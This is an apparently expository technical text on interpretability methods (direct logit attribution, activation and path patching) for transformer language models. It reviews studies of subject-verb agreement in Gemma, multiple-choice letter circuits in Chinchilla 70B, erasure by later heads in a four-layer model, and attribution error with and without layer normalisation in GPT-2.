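Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used both methods on a larger model, Gemma 2B, and a different task. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "has" for "executive". Each clean sentence had a corrupted counterpart in which the subject was switched from singular to plural or the reverse.

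Patching the heads at the last position had the largest effect for head 13.7 and the next largest for 17.4, while 17.7 reduced the model's preference for the correct verb. Among the MLPs, the one in layer 13 stood out, and attribution also ranked it first, followed by those in layers 14 to 16. The attention layers containing the three heads also contributed a lot, but most of the score came from the MLPs.

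The two methods partly agree. Both identify the layer 13 MLP as important, but patching also highlights head 13.7, whose main role, according to Ferrando and Costa-jussà, is to supply information to that MLP and later ones. Unlike the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which redirect later attention, 13.7 acts largely through neurons at its own position.

Attribution was more useful than patching for the next step because it divides an MLP's contribution among its neurons. Neuron 2069 contributed the most in the layer 13 MLP. It promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the dot product of head 13.7's output with this neuron's input weights was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. The head seems to write the subject's number along a single direction, which the neuron reads.

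To test this direction, which they had found in English sentences, they added it to the output of 13.7 on Spanish sentences with singular subjects. The model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it on plural sentences had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the direction controls the verb in both languages. It doesn't show how much of the effect passes through neuron 2069, because every later component could respond to the change. Path patching from 13.7 to that neuron would measure this.

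## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B: direct and total effects compared

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tests whether attribution and patching still work in a model as large as Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, or 5,200 components at each position. It applies RMSNorm before every attention and MLP layer and before the unembedding.

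### Knowing the answer and giving its letter

The task comes from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to accounting. A model must identify the correct option and then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the model produces the letter.

Results from smaller models show that the two steps are separate. The 7B version of Chinchilla scored 32 per cent when judged by the answer text it ranked highest, but 26 per cent, close to chance, when it had to give the letter. The 70B version scored 65 and 68 per cent on the same two measures. On artificial questions that only required picking the option that matched a given word, only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models spread their guesses evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with a letter without being able to choose the correct one.

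For the circuit analysis, Lieberum and colleagues used six topics on which Chinchilla does well. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token was the answer letter.

### Attribution with four candidate answers

The attribution formula is the usual one, with the root mean square (RMS) of the final residual stream as the frozen scale. With four candidates there is no single wrong answer to subtract, so Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the mean over the four letters:

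net contribution = contribution to the right letter − mean contribution to A, B, C and D

If a component adds c to the logit of the right letter and w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the logits of the wrong ones, what the paper calls its net direct effect is three quarters of the difference between c and the average of the w's. Apart from the factor of three quarters, this is the component's contribution to the logit difference between the right letter and the average wrong letter.

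Subtracting the mean over the four letters hides some components that the model needs. A component that adds 2 to all four letters scores zero, yet without it the model might not answer with a letter at all. Lieberum and colleagues found several such components and set them aside because they were studying how the model chooses among the letters. Subtracting the mean over the whole vocabulary would have included these components, but it would have mixed the choice of letter with whether the model answers with a letter. The score also doesn't show which wrong letters a component separates from the right one. A component that adds 2 to both A and B scores +1 when A is right, even though it does nothing to separate A from B.

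### The 45 largest contributors

On average over 128 prompts, a few components made moderately large contributions and many made small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1 per cent of the total, accounted for 80 per cent of the summed positive contributions.

The 80 per cent is a share of a sum that leaves out components whose contributions are consistently negative, so it is not a share of the final score. If the positive contributions came to 10 and the negative ones to −4, the top 45 components would contribute 8, but the final score would be 6.

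The averages also combine components that behave very differently. Most of the MLPs contributed strongly when one or two particular letters were correct, and contributed little or negatively otherwise. The heads fell roughly into groups by attention pattern. "Correct-letter" heads attend from the last position to the correct answer's letter and raise its logit. They include the largest contributor overall, head 62 of layer 40 (L40 H62). Other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, to all four letters about equally, or to the last few tokens of the prompt. Only L24 H18 and L28 H23 drew much from the part of the prompt containing the answer text.

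### Patching one component at a time

Lieberum and colleagues then patched each of the 45 components. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the component's output with its output on a second prompt with a different correct answer, and measured the change in the net logit of the second prompt's correct letter. This is denoising, with the second prompt as the clean prompt. The total effects followed the attributed contributions "only somewhat".

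The two components with the largest contributions had total effects much lower than those contributions. The different reference points of the two methods do not obviously explain this. An ideal correct-letter head would add v to the right letter and nothing to the others, so its attributed contribution would be 0.75v. In the unpatched run it would add v to a different letter and so contribute −0.25v to the letter of interest. If nothing else responds, patching should therefore raise that letter by v, a third more than the attributed contribution, but the measured total effects were smaller than the attributed contributions.

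The paper offers several hypotheses but doesn't settle on an explanation. Later layers may weaken logits that are too strong to calibrate confidence. Mixing activations from two prompts may have side effects, and the fixed RMS may distort the attribution.

The fixed RMS looks like the weakest candidate, partly because patching any one component changes the final RMS only slightly. Lieberum and colleagues make this argument themselves, on the grounds that the last layers supply most of the RMS. For example, adding a vector a tenth as long as the rest of the stream, and at right angles to it, changes the RMS by only 0.5 per cent. They make an exception for setting components in the last few layers to zero, which could change the RMS noticeably. That exception doesn't cover L40 H62, which is halfway up the model and whose output they replaced with one from a similar prompt. Still, the RMS rescales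 the whole score, so a small change in it can matter compared with one component's contribution. Comparing GPT-2 with and without layer normalisation tests this more directly.

Path patching from L40 H62 to the output could test the calibration hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching gives the same result whether a component acts through a later one or acts directly while a later one boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching would distinguish these cases.

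Head L24 H18, by contrast, had a small contribution and a very large total effect. To find out why, Lieberum and colleagues patched the path from each earlier component to the queries of the correct-letter heads and measured how much those heads then attended to the right letter. L24 H18 had the most notable and consistent effect. It attends from the last position to the end of the right answer's text, and its output at the last position steers the correct-letter heads towards the matching letter. L19 H51 and L26 H20 have similar attention patterns, and Lieberum and colleagues call all three heads "content gatherers". Their role resembles that of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small.

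L24 H18 was found partly by luck. The single-component tests covered only the 45 components with the largest contributions, and this head was included because it also has a small direct effect on the logits. A head with the same role but no direct effect would not have been tested.

Lieberum and colleagues considered using total effects to filter their list of 45 components, since later components may cancel a large contribution. After looking at 1,024 prompts, they dropped the idea and kept all 45. The total effects varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. L30 H26, for example, had a median effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. When B was the right answer, nearly all of the 45 had negative total effects. The researchers were not sure why, but suspected that backup behaviour, a form of self-repair, was distorting the results of patching one component at a time.

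### Patching all 45 together

The last test ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs on the second prompt, which had a different answer. When scored against the second prompt's answer, the patched model recovered most of its normal performance on that prompt, measured by both accuracy and loss (the negative log-probability of the correct letter).

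Part of this follows from arithmetic. If no other component changed its output and the RMS stayed the same, the logits would change by exactly the sum of the differences in what the 45 components write, and Lieberum and colleagues had picked these components because they write a lot. The test could still have failed, because every unpatched component after the first patch could also change its output. Together these changes might have reversed the effect on the logits, but they mostly did not.

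The joint patch also blocks some of the compensation that can distort single patches. Patching only L40 H62 lets later members of the 45 offset its effect, but the joint patch fixes all 45 at their values from the second prompt. L40 H62's low total effect is therefore compatible with the joint patch's success if the components that offset it are among the 45.

The effects of patching components one at a time do not determine the effect of patching them together, because components can interact. For two components, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term, defined as whatever remains. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for noising, and the same algebra holds for denoising: a set has one interaction term for every group of two or more members. With 45 components there are about 35 trillion such groups, so nobody can measure the terms separately,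 but one joint patch gives their total effect. The prompts with B as the answer suggest that the interactions are large. Nearly all 45 single effects are negative on those prompts and can hardly add up to a recovery, so if the joint patch works there too, the interactions must be responsible.

Zhang and Nanda patched several adjacent MLP layers together on factual questions and compared the effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. The joint patch typically had a peak effect at least 20 per cent higher.

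In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also patched a set of components ranked by direct effect. They asked Llama-2 chat models to complete a factual statement but forbade the correct word, such as "California" for the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. In the 7B model, they took component outputs from a prompt with this ban and swapped them into a run without it. Swapping the top 35 of 1,057 components suppressed the right answer as strongly as swapping all of them. For the 13B and 70B models, it took 36 and 34 components. But these swaps changed only the final sum, so later components never responded, and swapping everything reproduces the other prompt's output by construction. The result shows that a few components produce most of the suppression and that the other 1,022 add almost nothing on balance. The Chinchilla test is more demanding because the rest of the model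 could respond to the patch.

Even so, the joint test does not show that the 45 components are the whole circuit, or that all 45 are necessary. A component's output copied from the clean run already reflects all the clean computation that came before it, so denoising can succeed with only a cross-section of the circuit, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge. Their 45 components lie mostly at the circuit's output end.

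Attribution reduced 5,200 candidates to 45 with one run per prompt instead of one run per component. Patching then confirmed the choice of those 45 much better than it confirmed their ranking. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a post announcing the paper, Nanda wrote that the standard techniques "basically continued to work" at this scale, but that the project took many months of manual effort.

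### What the correct-letter heads respond to

Lieberum and colleagues next asked what information the correct-letter heads use to find the right letter. They compressed each head's queries and keys (the vectors that queries are compared with) to three dimensions, which captured 65 to 80 per cent of the variation. Compressing the values as well barely changed the heads' attributed contributions. Patching in attention patterns computed from the compressed queries and keys had the same effect on the loss as patching in the full patterns.

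In Chinchilla 70B, the two methods agreed only for questions with answers labelled A to D. When the labels were random capital letters, the compressed version recovered between a third and half of the loss. The three dimensions seem to encode partly an item's place in a list and partly its particular letter. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly even without patching, and the correct-letter heads apparently contributed nothing.

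### The same task in open models

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar division of labour in Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers. They moved the right answer to another place in the list and patched the residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. The predicted letter switched at layer 24, and patching individual heads traced the switch to a single head. In the attribution results, the attention outputs that favoured the right letter over the others came from later layers (26, 27 and 29). The head in layer 24 probably supplies information that the later layers turn into a letter, much as L24 H18 does in Chinchilla. Unlike Chinchilla's MLPs, Olmo's raised all four letters about equally, so subtracting the mean would remove most of their contribution.

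Both studies concentrate on the last position, and Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, argue that this may miss a choice the model has already made. They trained linear classifiers on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, in the middle layers, the classifiers could identify which option the model would choose. They could identify its letter only near the point where the model answers. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without reordering the options, the early signal followed the option and the late signal followed the letter.

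Patching the directions that the classifiers used had a negligible effect at the end of the options and a large one at the final token. So although the signal is already readable at the end of the options, those directions do not control the answer there.

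## A four-layer model in which later heads cancel an earlier head's contribution

Lieberum and colleagues could not determine why Chinchilla's two largest contributors had such modest total effects, though they suspected that later layers might weaken what those components write. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023; BlackboxNLP workshop, 2024) traced such a case in a model small enough to check every component. The model, GELU-4L, follows the design of GPT-2 but has only four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers per position.

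### Erasure and how to measure it

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a transformer has far more neurons and head outputs than its residual stream has dimensions. Space in the stream should therefore be scarce, and they speculated that some components free it by clearing what earlier components wrote. Janiak and colleagues call this erasure. A component writes a vector to the stream, later components read and use it, and then an erasing component reads it and writes its negative.

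To find such cases they defined the projection ratio, which measures how much of a vector b is present in a vector a:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖² is the squared length of b. Suppose that a head writes b = (3, 4) and that the rest of the stream is (4, −3), at right angles to b. The stream is then a = (7, 1), and a · b is 21 + 4 = 25. The squared length of b is also 25, so the ratio is 1 and all of b is present. Now a later head writes (−2.7, −3.6). The stream becomes (4.3, −2.6), its dot product with b is 12.9 − 10.4 = 2.5, and the ratio falls to 0.1. The later head's own output has a ratio of −0.9 with b, which is exactly the size of the drop, because ratios with the same b add up.

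The ratio includes everything that lies along b, whichever component put it there, so a fall in the ratio is not enough to show that any component responded to b.

### Following head L0H2

Janiak and colleagues compared each component's output with the residual stream at every later point, using 300 random samples from the training data. The most striking case was head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2). The ratio is about 1 just after L0H2 writes and stays there through the end of layer 1, but it falls to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 write.

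Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write output that opposes L0H2's. The median ratio of their summed output to L0H2's is −0.907, so they typically cancel about 91 per cent of it. In the middle half of the cases, the ratio is between −0.700 and −1.128. A ratio below −1 means that the six heads more than cancel L0H2's output, leaving a remainder in the opposite direction.

To test whether the six heads were writing a fixed vector that happens to point the other way, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the erasing heads use to compute their values. The heads could no longer copy anything L0H2 had written, and the ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91 instead of falling to 0.12. They estimate that about 85 per cent of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this route. The ratio still fell somewhat after layer 2, which suggests that later components also erase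 L0H2's output.

### The effect on attribution

When one component erases another's output, the final sum includes both the output vector and its negative. Direct logit attribution assigns the vector to L0H2 and the negative to the erasing heads. These attributions are arithmetically correct, but a reader would see an early head that favours an answer and later heads that oppose it, even though most of what these heads write cancels before it reaches the logits.

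Janiak and colleagues measured this cancellation on 30 training samples, using the logit difference between the model's two highest-ranked tokens at each position. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on L0H2, which is the heads' normal output minus their output with L0H2's vector set to zero. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. So if L0H2 contributes 1.0, the erasing heads contribute about −0.61, leaving about 0.39.

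That is more than the roughly 9 per cent one might expect from the median projection ratio. The two figures can differ because the ratio measures removal along L0H2's own output, while the contributions depend on the answer direction, which separates two particular tokens. The erasing heads also write partly in directions other than that of L0H2's output, and some of this can fall along the answer direction.

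The offset is hard to spot in an ordinary list of contributions. Using the whole output of the six heads, rather than only the part that depends on L0H2, gave a correlation of only about −0.16, probably because these heads do much besides erasing.

Ablating a head measures its net contribution if later heads can respond. Setting L0H2's output to zero removes its 1.0 and also the −0.61 that later heads write in response, so the score should fall by 0.39 if nothing else reacts. (Some of the self-repair in larger models works this way, through MLP neurons that undo earlier writes.) If the experimenter instead holds the erasing heads at their original outputs, the score falls by the full 1.0, apart from any change in the normalisation scale. Agreement between attribution and this direct effect therefore doesn't rule out erasure.

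*AtP* (2024) divides a component's direct effect by its total effect and treats a high ratio as a sign of cancellation. Among components with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Of the components that attribution patching had most seriously underestimated, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, and a third had no direct effect. On the figures above, L0H2's ratio would be about 2.6.

### Four prompts built to mislead

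Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output. They picked four and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next token.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
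| A Python class definition that ends in "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, attribution gives L0H2 a substantial share of the lead. If the head used the words "on the top or" to predict "bottom", it should lose that contribution when it no longer has access to those words. The researchers replaced L0H2's input with its input on 300 unrelated texts of the same length, one at a time, and its attributed contribution hardly changed. The same replacement drastically changed the contributions of the heads that contributed most on these prompts.

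L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" over "top" whatever the text is about, and its contribution carries no information about the cupboard. Its output is nearly constant, which may also explain how later attention heads can cancel it. An attention head averages over positions, so it can cancel what L0H2 wrote at the current position only if it attends to that position or if L0H2 wrote nearly the same vector at the positions it attends to.

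The paper concludes that L0H2 "does not directly contribute" to these predictions, but the test can't establish that. Janiak and colleagues tracked L0H2's attributed contribution and did not report what happened to the model's actual logit difference. If nothing cancelled it, a constant contribution towards "bottom" would help cause the prediction, much as a bias term does, although it wouldn't explain how the model used this prompt.

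### Cancelled writes, constant writes and what to do about them

L0H2 shows two separate faults in the usual reading of attribution, which counts writes that later components cancel and treats constant writes as responses to the prompt. The unrelated-text test detects only constant writes. Suppose a head wrote towards "bottom" on this prompt and towards "top" on another, and a later head cancelled both writes. The first head's attributed contribution would change with the text, so that head would pass the test despite having no effect on the output.

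A small example shows which remedy works for which fault. The right answer is "bottom" on the first prompt and "top" on the second. On the first prompt, a head has an attributed contribution of 2 towards "bottom" over "top". If the head varies with the prompt, it contributes 2 towards the right answer on each prompt, but if it is constant, it contributes 2 towards "bottom" on both. In cases with an eraser, the eraser cancels the head's entire contribution. The normalisation scale is fixed.

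| Method | Varies, cancelled | Constant, not cancelled | Constant, cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution on one prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding the eraser's contribution | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Averaging over both prompts, right answer minus wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting the attribution on the other prompt | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching in the head's output from the other prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 | 0 |

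Adding the eraser's contribution to the writer's accounts for cancellation, but the experimenter first has to find the eraser. In GELU-4L, this meant comparing L0H2's output with that of every later component, then separating the part of the erasers' output that depends on L0H2 from the rest. Even then, the layer 2 heads offset only about 61 per cent of L0H2's contribution.

The paper recommends averaging over prompts with different right answers, but this removes a contribution that is the same on every prompt only if the answers balance. They do balance in the paired prompts of the indirect-object task, but if "bottom" were usually the right answer, most of L0H2's contribution would remain in the average. Averaging also doesn't help when a head's output varies with the prompt and a later head cancels it.

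Subtracting the attribution on a contrasting prompt removes a constant write without requiring balance. The unrelated-text test is essentially this subtraction, and for L0H2 the result was close to zero. A related check is to replace a component's term in the sum with its average over many inputs. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) did this for the MLP layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that their direct effect on the image representation was negligible. But if a write varies and a later head cancels it, subtraction makes the attribution more misleading, as the 4 in the table shows.

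Patching is the only method in the table that gives zero in all three cases, and Janiak and colleagues recommend it alongside attribution. The later heads must be recomputed after the patch, because holding the eraser's output fixed makes the result 4 again. Patching between prompts still misses whatever the two prompts share, which may include L0H2's nearly constant output. Layer 1 components may depend on that output, but swapping it between prompts would change almost nothing. Zero ablation could reveal the dependence.

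### Erasure in larger models

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and left open how far the result generalises. Later work has found frequent cancellation in larger models, though mostly by comparing whole layers.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tends to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine typically between −0.15 and −0.3. For two outputs of equal length, the cosine equals the projection ratio, so a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first one wrote. The cosine between random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions would rarely fall outside ±0.03.

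As in GELU-4L, the opposition depends on what the earlier layer wrote. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up a layer's output in the input to the next layer, the next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly. The reversal is also selective. They approximated the next layer's response as linear and examined the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's output was strongest, which together account for at least 15 per cent of its variance. The most common response was close to −1, which is complete reversal, but in a smaller group of directions the next layer added about half as much again. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

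The pattern is absent from GPT-2, the model whose design GELU-4L follows, but erasure could still occur there. In GELU-4L, L0H2's output disappears two layers after the head writes it, so a comparison of neighbouring layers could miss a similar case in GPT-2.

In the four-layer model, later attention heads erase L0H2's output, whereas Patrawala and colleagues found that MLPs do most of the reversal in larger models. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, a learned linear map could in principle correct attribution for cancellation by later heads, but not for the nonlinear transformations in MLPs.

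In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the accumulated residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, on ten maths problems. After the first few layers, the cosine is negative for most of the first half of the model. It turns positive around the middle, where later layers begin to reinforce what is already in the stream. They caution that models may store many features in overlapping directions, in which case a negative cosine need not mean that a layer erased any particular feature.

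Some components of large models also write nearly constant values that later components cancel, as happens with L0H2. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines the enormous values that Llama and Qwen models carry in a few dimensions of the stream at a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the second layer's MLP writes these values, and the second-to-last layer's MLP writes values of similar size with the opposite sign. Attribution at one of those tokens could therefore show two huge contributions that nearly cancel.

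*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counted contributions to the predicted token in eighteen models, neuron by neuron and channel by channel within the attention heads. The contributions against the token added up to a median of seven times the net score. This total doesn't measure erasure alone, because some components may favour another token. In a model Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, a vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one written in the last third kept up to eight tenths.

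## GPT-2 with and without layer normalisation: the error from a fixed scale

Attribution holds the final normalisation scale fixed, so a component's attributed contribution can differ from its effect even when no later component responds to it. To see how much this matters, researchers have worked out how the change in scale affects a logit, measured the error across all the heads of GPT-2 small, and retrained GPT-2 to work without normalisation.

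### The step that does not fold into the weights

GPT-2 small has 25 normalisations, two in each layer and one before the unembedding. A researcher can merge each one's centring, gain and bias into neighbouring weights without changing the model's output, just as the gain and centring moved into the answer direction w. RMSNorm usually has only a gain to merge.

The division in layer normalisation is not linear, because the divisor is computed from the vector being normalised, whereas the model's weights are the same for any text. If the vector doubles in length, a linear map doubles its output, but the division gives almost the same output as before. The small difference comes from a tiny constant inside the standard deviation that prevents division by zero. Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, avoids the problem because at inference it divides by averages stored during training.

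### How a change of scale alters a logit

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect for a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia, where the attention and MLP run in parallel and the head's output goes straight to the final normalisation. In GPT-2, the last MLP also takes the last heads' output as input. The derivation holds in GPT-2 for neurons in the last MLP, and for any head if the experimenter keeps all later components fixed.

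Let x be the final stream, w the answer direction and S the scale in the ordinary run. An ablation changes the component's output by a vector d, and the scale becomes S′. Leaving out the constant b, which the division does not touch,

logit before = (w · x) / S

logit after = (w · x + w · d) / S′ = (S/S′) × [(w · x)/S + (w · d)/S]

The first term in the square brackets is the old logit. The second is the change in the component's attributed contribution, measured with the old scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

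change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in attributed contribution

When the scale is fixed, S/S′ is 1, so the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly the change in contribution. The table shows the effect of removing a contribution of 0.5 when the scale is not fixed.

| Score before | S/S′ | Rescaling of the old score | Rescaled loss of the contribution | Change in score |
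|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1.02 | +0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 1.06 | +0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 1.02 | +0.06 | −0.51 | −0.45 |

The component supplied 5 per cent of a logit of 10. If removing it lowers the scale by 2 per cent, the logit falls by only 0.31. If removing it lowers the scale by nearly 6 per cent, the logit rises, although the component had been contributing towards it. The logit falls when the scale drops by less than the component's 5 per cent share, and rises when the scale drops by more.

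A component need not be enormous for its removal to lower the scale by a few per cent. The objection to blaming the fixed scale in Chinchilla was that a vector a tenth as long as the rest of the stream, and at right angles to it, changes the scale by only 0.5 per cent. But if that vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the rest, S/S′ on removal is about 1.025, a shift five times as large. Rushing and Nanda think such overlap is common, because components that predict the same token tend to write in similar directions. An unrelated replacement is unlikely to share that direction, so it doesn't restore the lost length.

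### Choosing a score and a replacement

The rescaling term grows with the score, which is another reason to use the logit difference rather than a single logit. In the last row of the table, the score is a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 10, and the change is within 10 per cent of the attributed contribution. The indirect-object task is close to this case. Removing name mover 9.9 lowered the scale by about 4 per cent, but rescaling raised the score by only about 0.1.

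However, taking a difference helps only if the difference is small. Rushing and Nanda point out that two tokens' logits can differ by about 10, in which case a ratio of 1.02 again adds 0.2. They regard a head's contribution as significant above about 1, so 0.2 is noticeable. Comparing the right answer with a plausible rival keeps the added term smaller than comparing it with a token the model would never choose.

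The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda ablated one last-layer head of Pythia-160M on a million tokens and looked at the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale fell on 91 per cent of those tokens when they used the head's output on other text, on 99 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head contributed positively, as in the third row of the table. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale more than the other two replacements did for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

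They advise avoiding zero ablation, using path patching, or freezing the normalisation during the ablation. A frozen run differs from the real model, which does rescale its stream, but it separates the response of later components from the arithmetical effect of rescaling. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses freezing to study the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers and reusing every divisor from the intact run. The known backup heads kept 0.81 of the growth in importance that the ablation normally produces, so most of their response is not due to rescaling. Average growth among the other heads went from roughly zero to slightly negative, which made the backups easier to identify. Rescaling also explains only part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured in Pythia.

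### Retraining GPT-2 without normalisation

Freezing a scale for one experiment doesn't change the original model. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues permanently removed the division by the scale from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. They extended a method that Heimersheim had tried on GPT-2 small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024).

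The method replaces the standard deviation with a constant, its average over many tokens, and then continues training so that the rest of the model can adapt. Replacing every normalisation at once damaged the model irreparably, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time. In GPT-2 small, they began with the normalisations before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then replaced those that feed the queries and keys of the attention heads, then those that feed the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. They made the 37 replacements two or three training steps apart, with about half a million tokens per step, and continued training to step 300.

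A constant divisor works only if the standard deviation varies little, but GPT-2's first token usually has a far longer vector than the rest. Baroni and colleagues therefore penalised differences in standard deviation between positions during training. They also fine-tuned control models for the same number of steps with normalisation and without the penalty.

The altered models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered version of The Pile, a large collection of mixed text, the loss of GPT-2 small rose from 2.790 to 2.876, compared with 2.811 for the control model. For GPT-2 XL, it rose from 2.374 to 2.399. More training did not close the gap with the control models.

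*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for a model the size of GPT-2 that uses a different attention function, sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero. Replacing its 25 normalisations raised the loss by only 0.0087, although the increase might have been larger without the extra training.

Only the last of these replacements matters for attribution at the output. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a rival method that reaches similar losses on all four sizes of GPT-2 but keeps the final normalisation. The method simplifies the inner layers, but direct logit attribution is no more exact than in the original model, because the only division it holds fixed, the one in the final normalisation, is still there.

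### The error across GPT-2 small's heads

Baroni and colleagues compared each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads' attributed contribution to the logit of the correct next token with its exact direct effect, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They calculated the direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream, recomputing the normalisation and measuring how far the logit fell. Later components don't respond to the subtraction, and both measures use a vector of zeros as the baseline for the head's output, so only the scale can make them disagree.

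They reported the average size of the gap as a percentage of the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Error of attribution | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation kept | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, normalisation removed | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The error is zero because the final divisor is a constant, so subtracting a vector from the stream must change the logit by exactly that vector's contribution. The measurement therefore confirms that the code works but adds no new information about the model. The control's interval overlaps heavily with the original's, so the data don't show that fine-tuning by itself made attribution worse.

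An error of about half looks alarming, but the formula makes it less surprising. The gap between attribution and the exact direct effect of removing a component is

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit − contribution)

With a logit of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the gap is 0.19 and the true direct effect is 0.31, an error of 61 per cent. Most of the gap comes from rescaling the other components' contributions. A head with a small contribution can therefore have a large relative error, and on ordinary text most heads contribute little to any given token.

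The percentage probably also includes some error that makes no difference to the model's predictions. Baroni and colleagues scored the logit of a single token, and their formulas do not subtract the average logit first, whereas Rushing and Nanda do. If the stream contributes the same large constant to every token's logit, rescaling changes that constant equally for all tokens. This change does not affect the softmax output, but it still counts as error in the correct token's logit. Measuring logit differences instead might well give a smaller percentage.

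The percentage error also doesn't show whether attribution picks out the right heads. Suppose that two heads have direct effects of 1.0 and 0.6. Attributions of 1.5 and 0.9 would have an error of 50 per cent, and so would attributions of 0.6 and 1.0, but the second pair reverses the order of the heads. The percentage is also an average over all heads, so the error could be much lower, or higher, for the few large contributors that researchers usually care about.

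The 49 per cent is a poor explanation for the modest total effects of Chinchilla's two largest contributors. Lieberum and colleagues replaced those contributors' outputs with ones from similar prompts, and scored the right letter against the average of four letters. Both choices should make the rescaling term far smaller than it would be if they had subtracted a whole head and scored one logit.

To avoid the error, one can compute the exact direct effect in the original model without retraining, using only the final stream and the component's output from the ordinary run. But exact direct effects don't add up to the output. When two identical vectors make up the whole stream, each has a direct effect of zero even though together they supply the entire score. Attribution with a fixed scale is therefore better for dividing up a score, while the recomputed effect better predicts what happens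 if one component is removed.

Even a perfect match would apply only to the direct route. In the model without normalisation, later components can still change their outputs in response to an ablation, so the ablation's total effect can differ from the attributed contribution, as it does in the original model.

### Attribution patching does not improve

Many researchers also expected normalisation to be a main cause of error in attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation to activation patching. Nanda had called normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" in that setting. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a real patch can change the stream's direction a lot, and dividing by the stream's scale makes the output depend on its direction and not its length.

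Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect-object prompts. They patched the residual stream at each layer and position in GPT-2 small, the fine-tuned control and the model without normalisation, and compared the true effect with the gradient estimate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalisation reduced the error. The average difference over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

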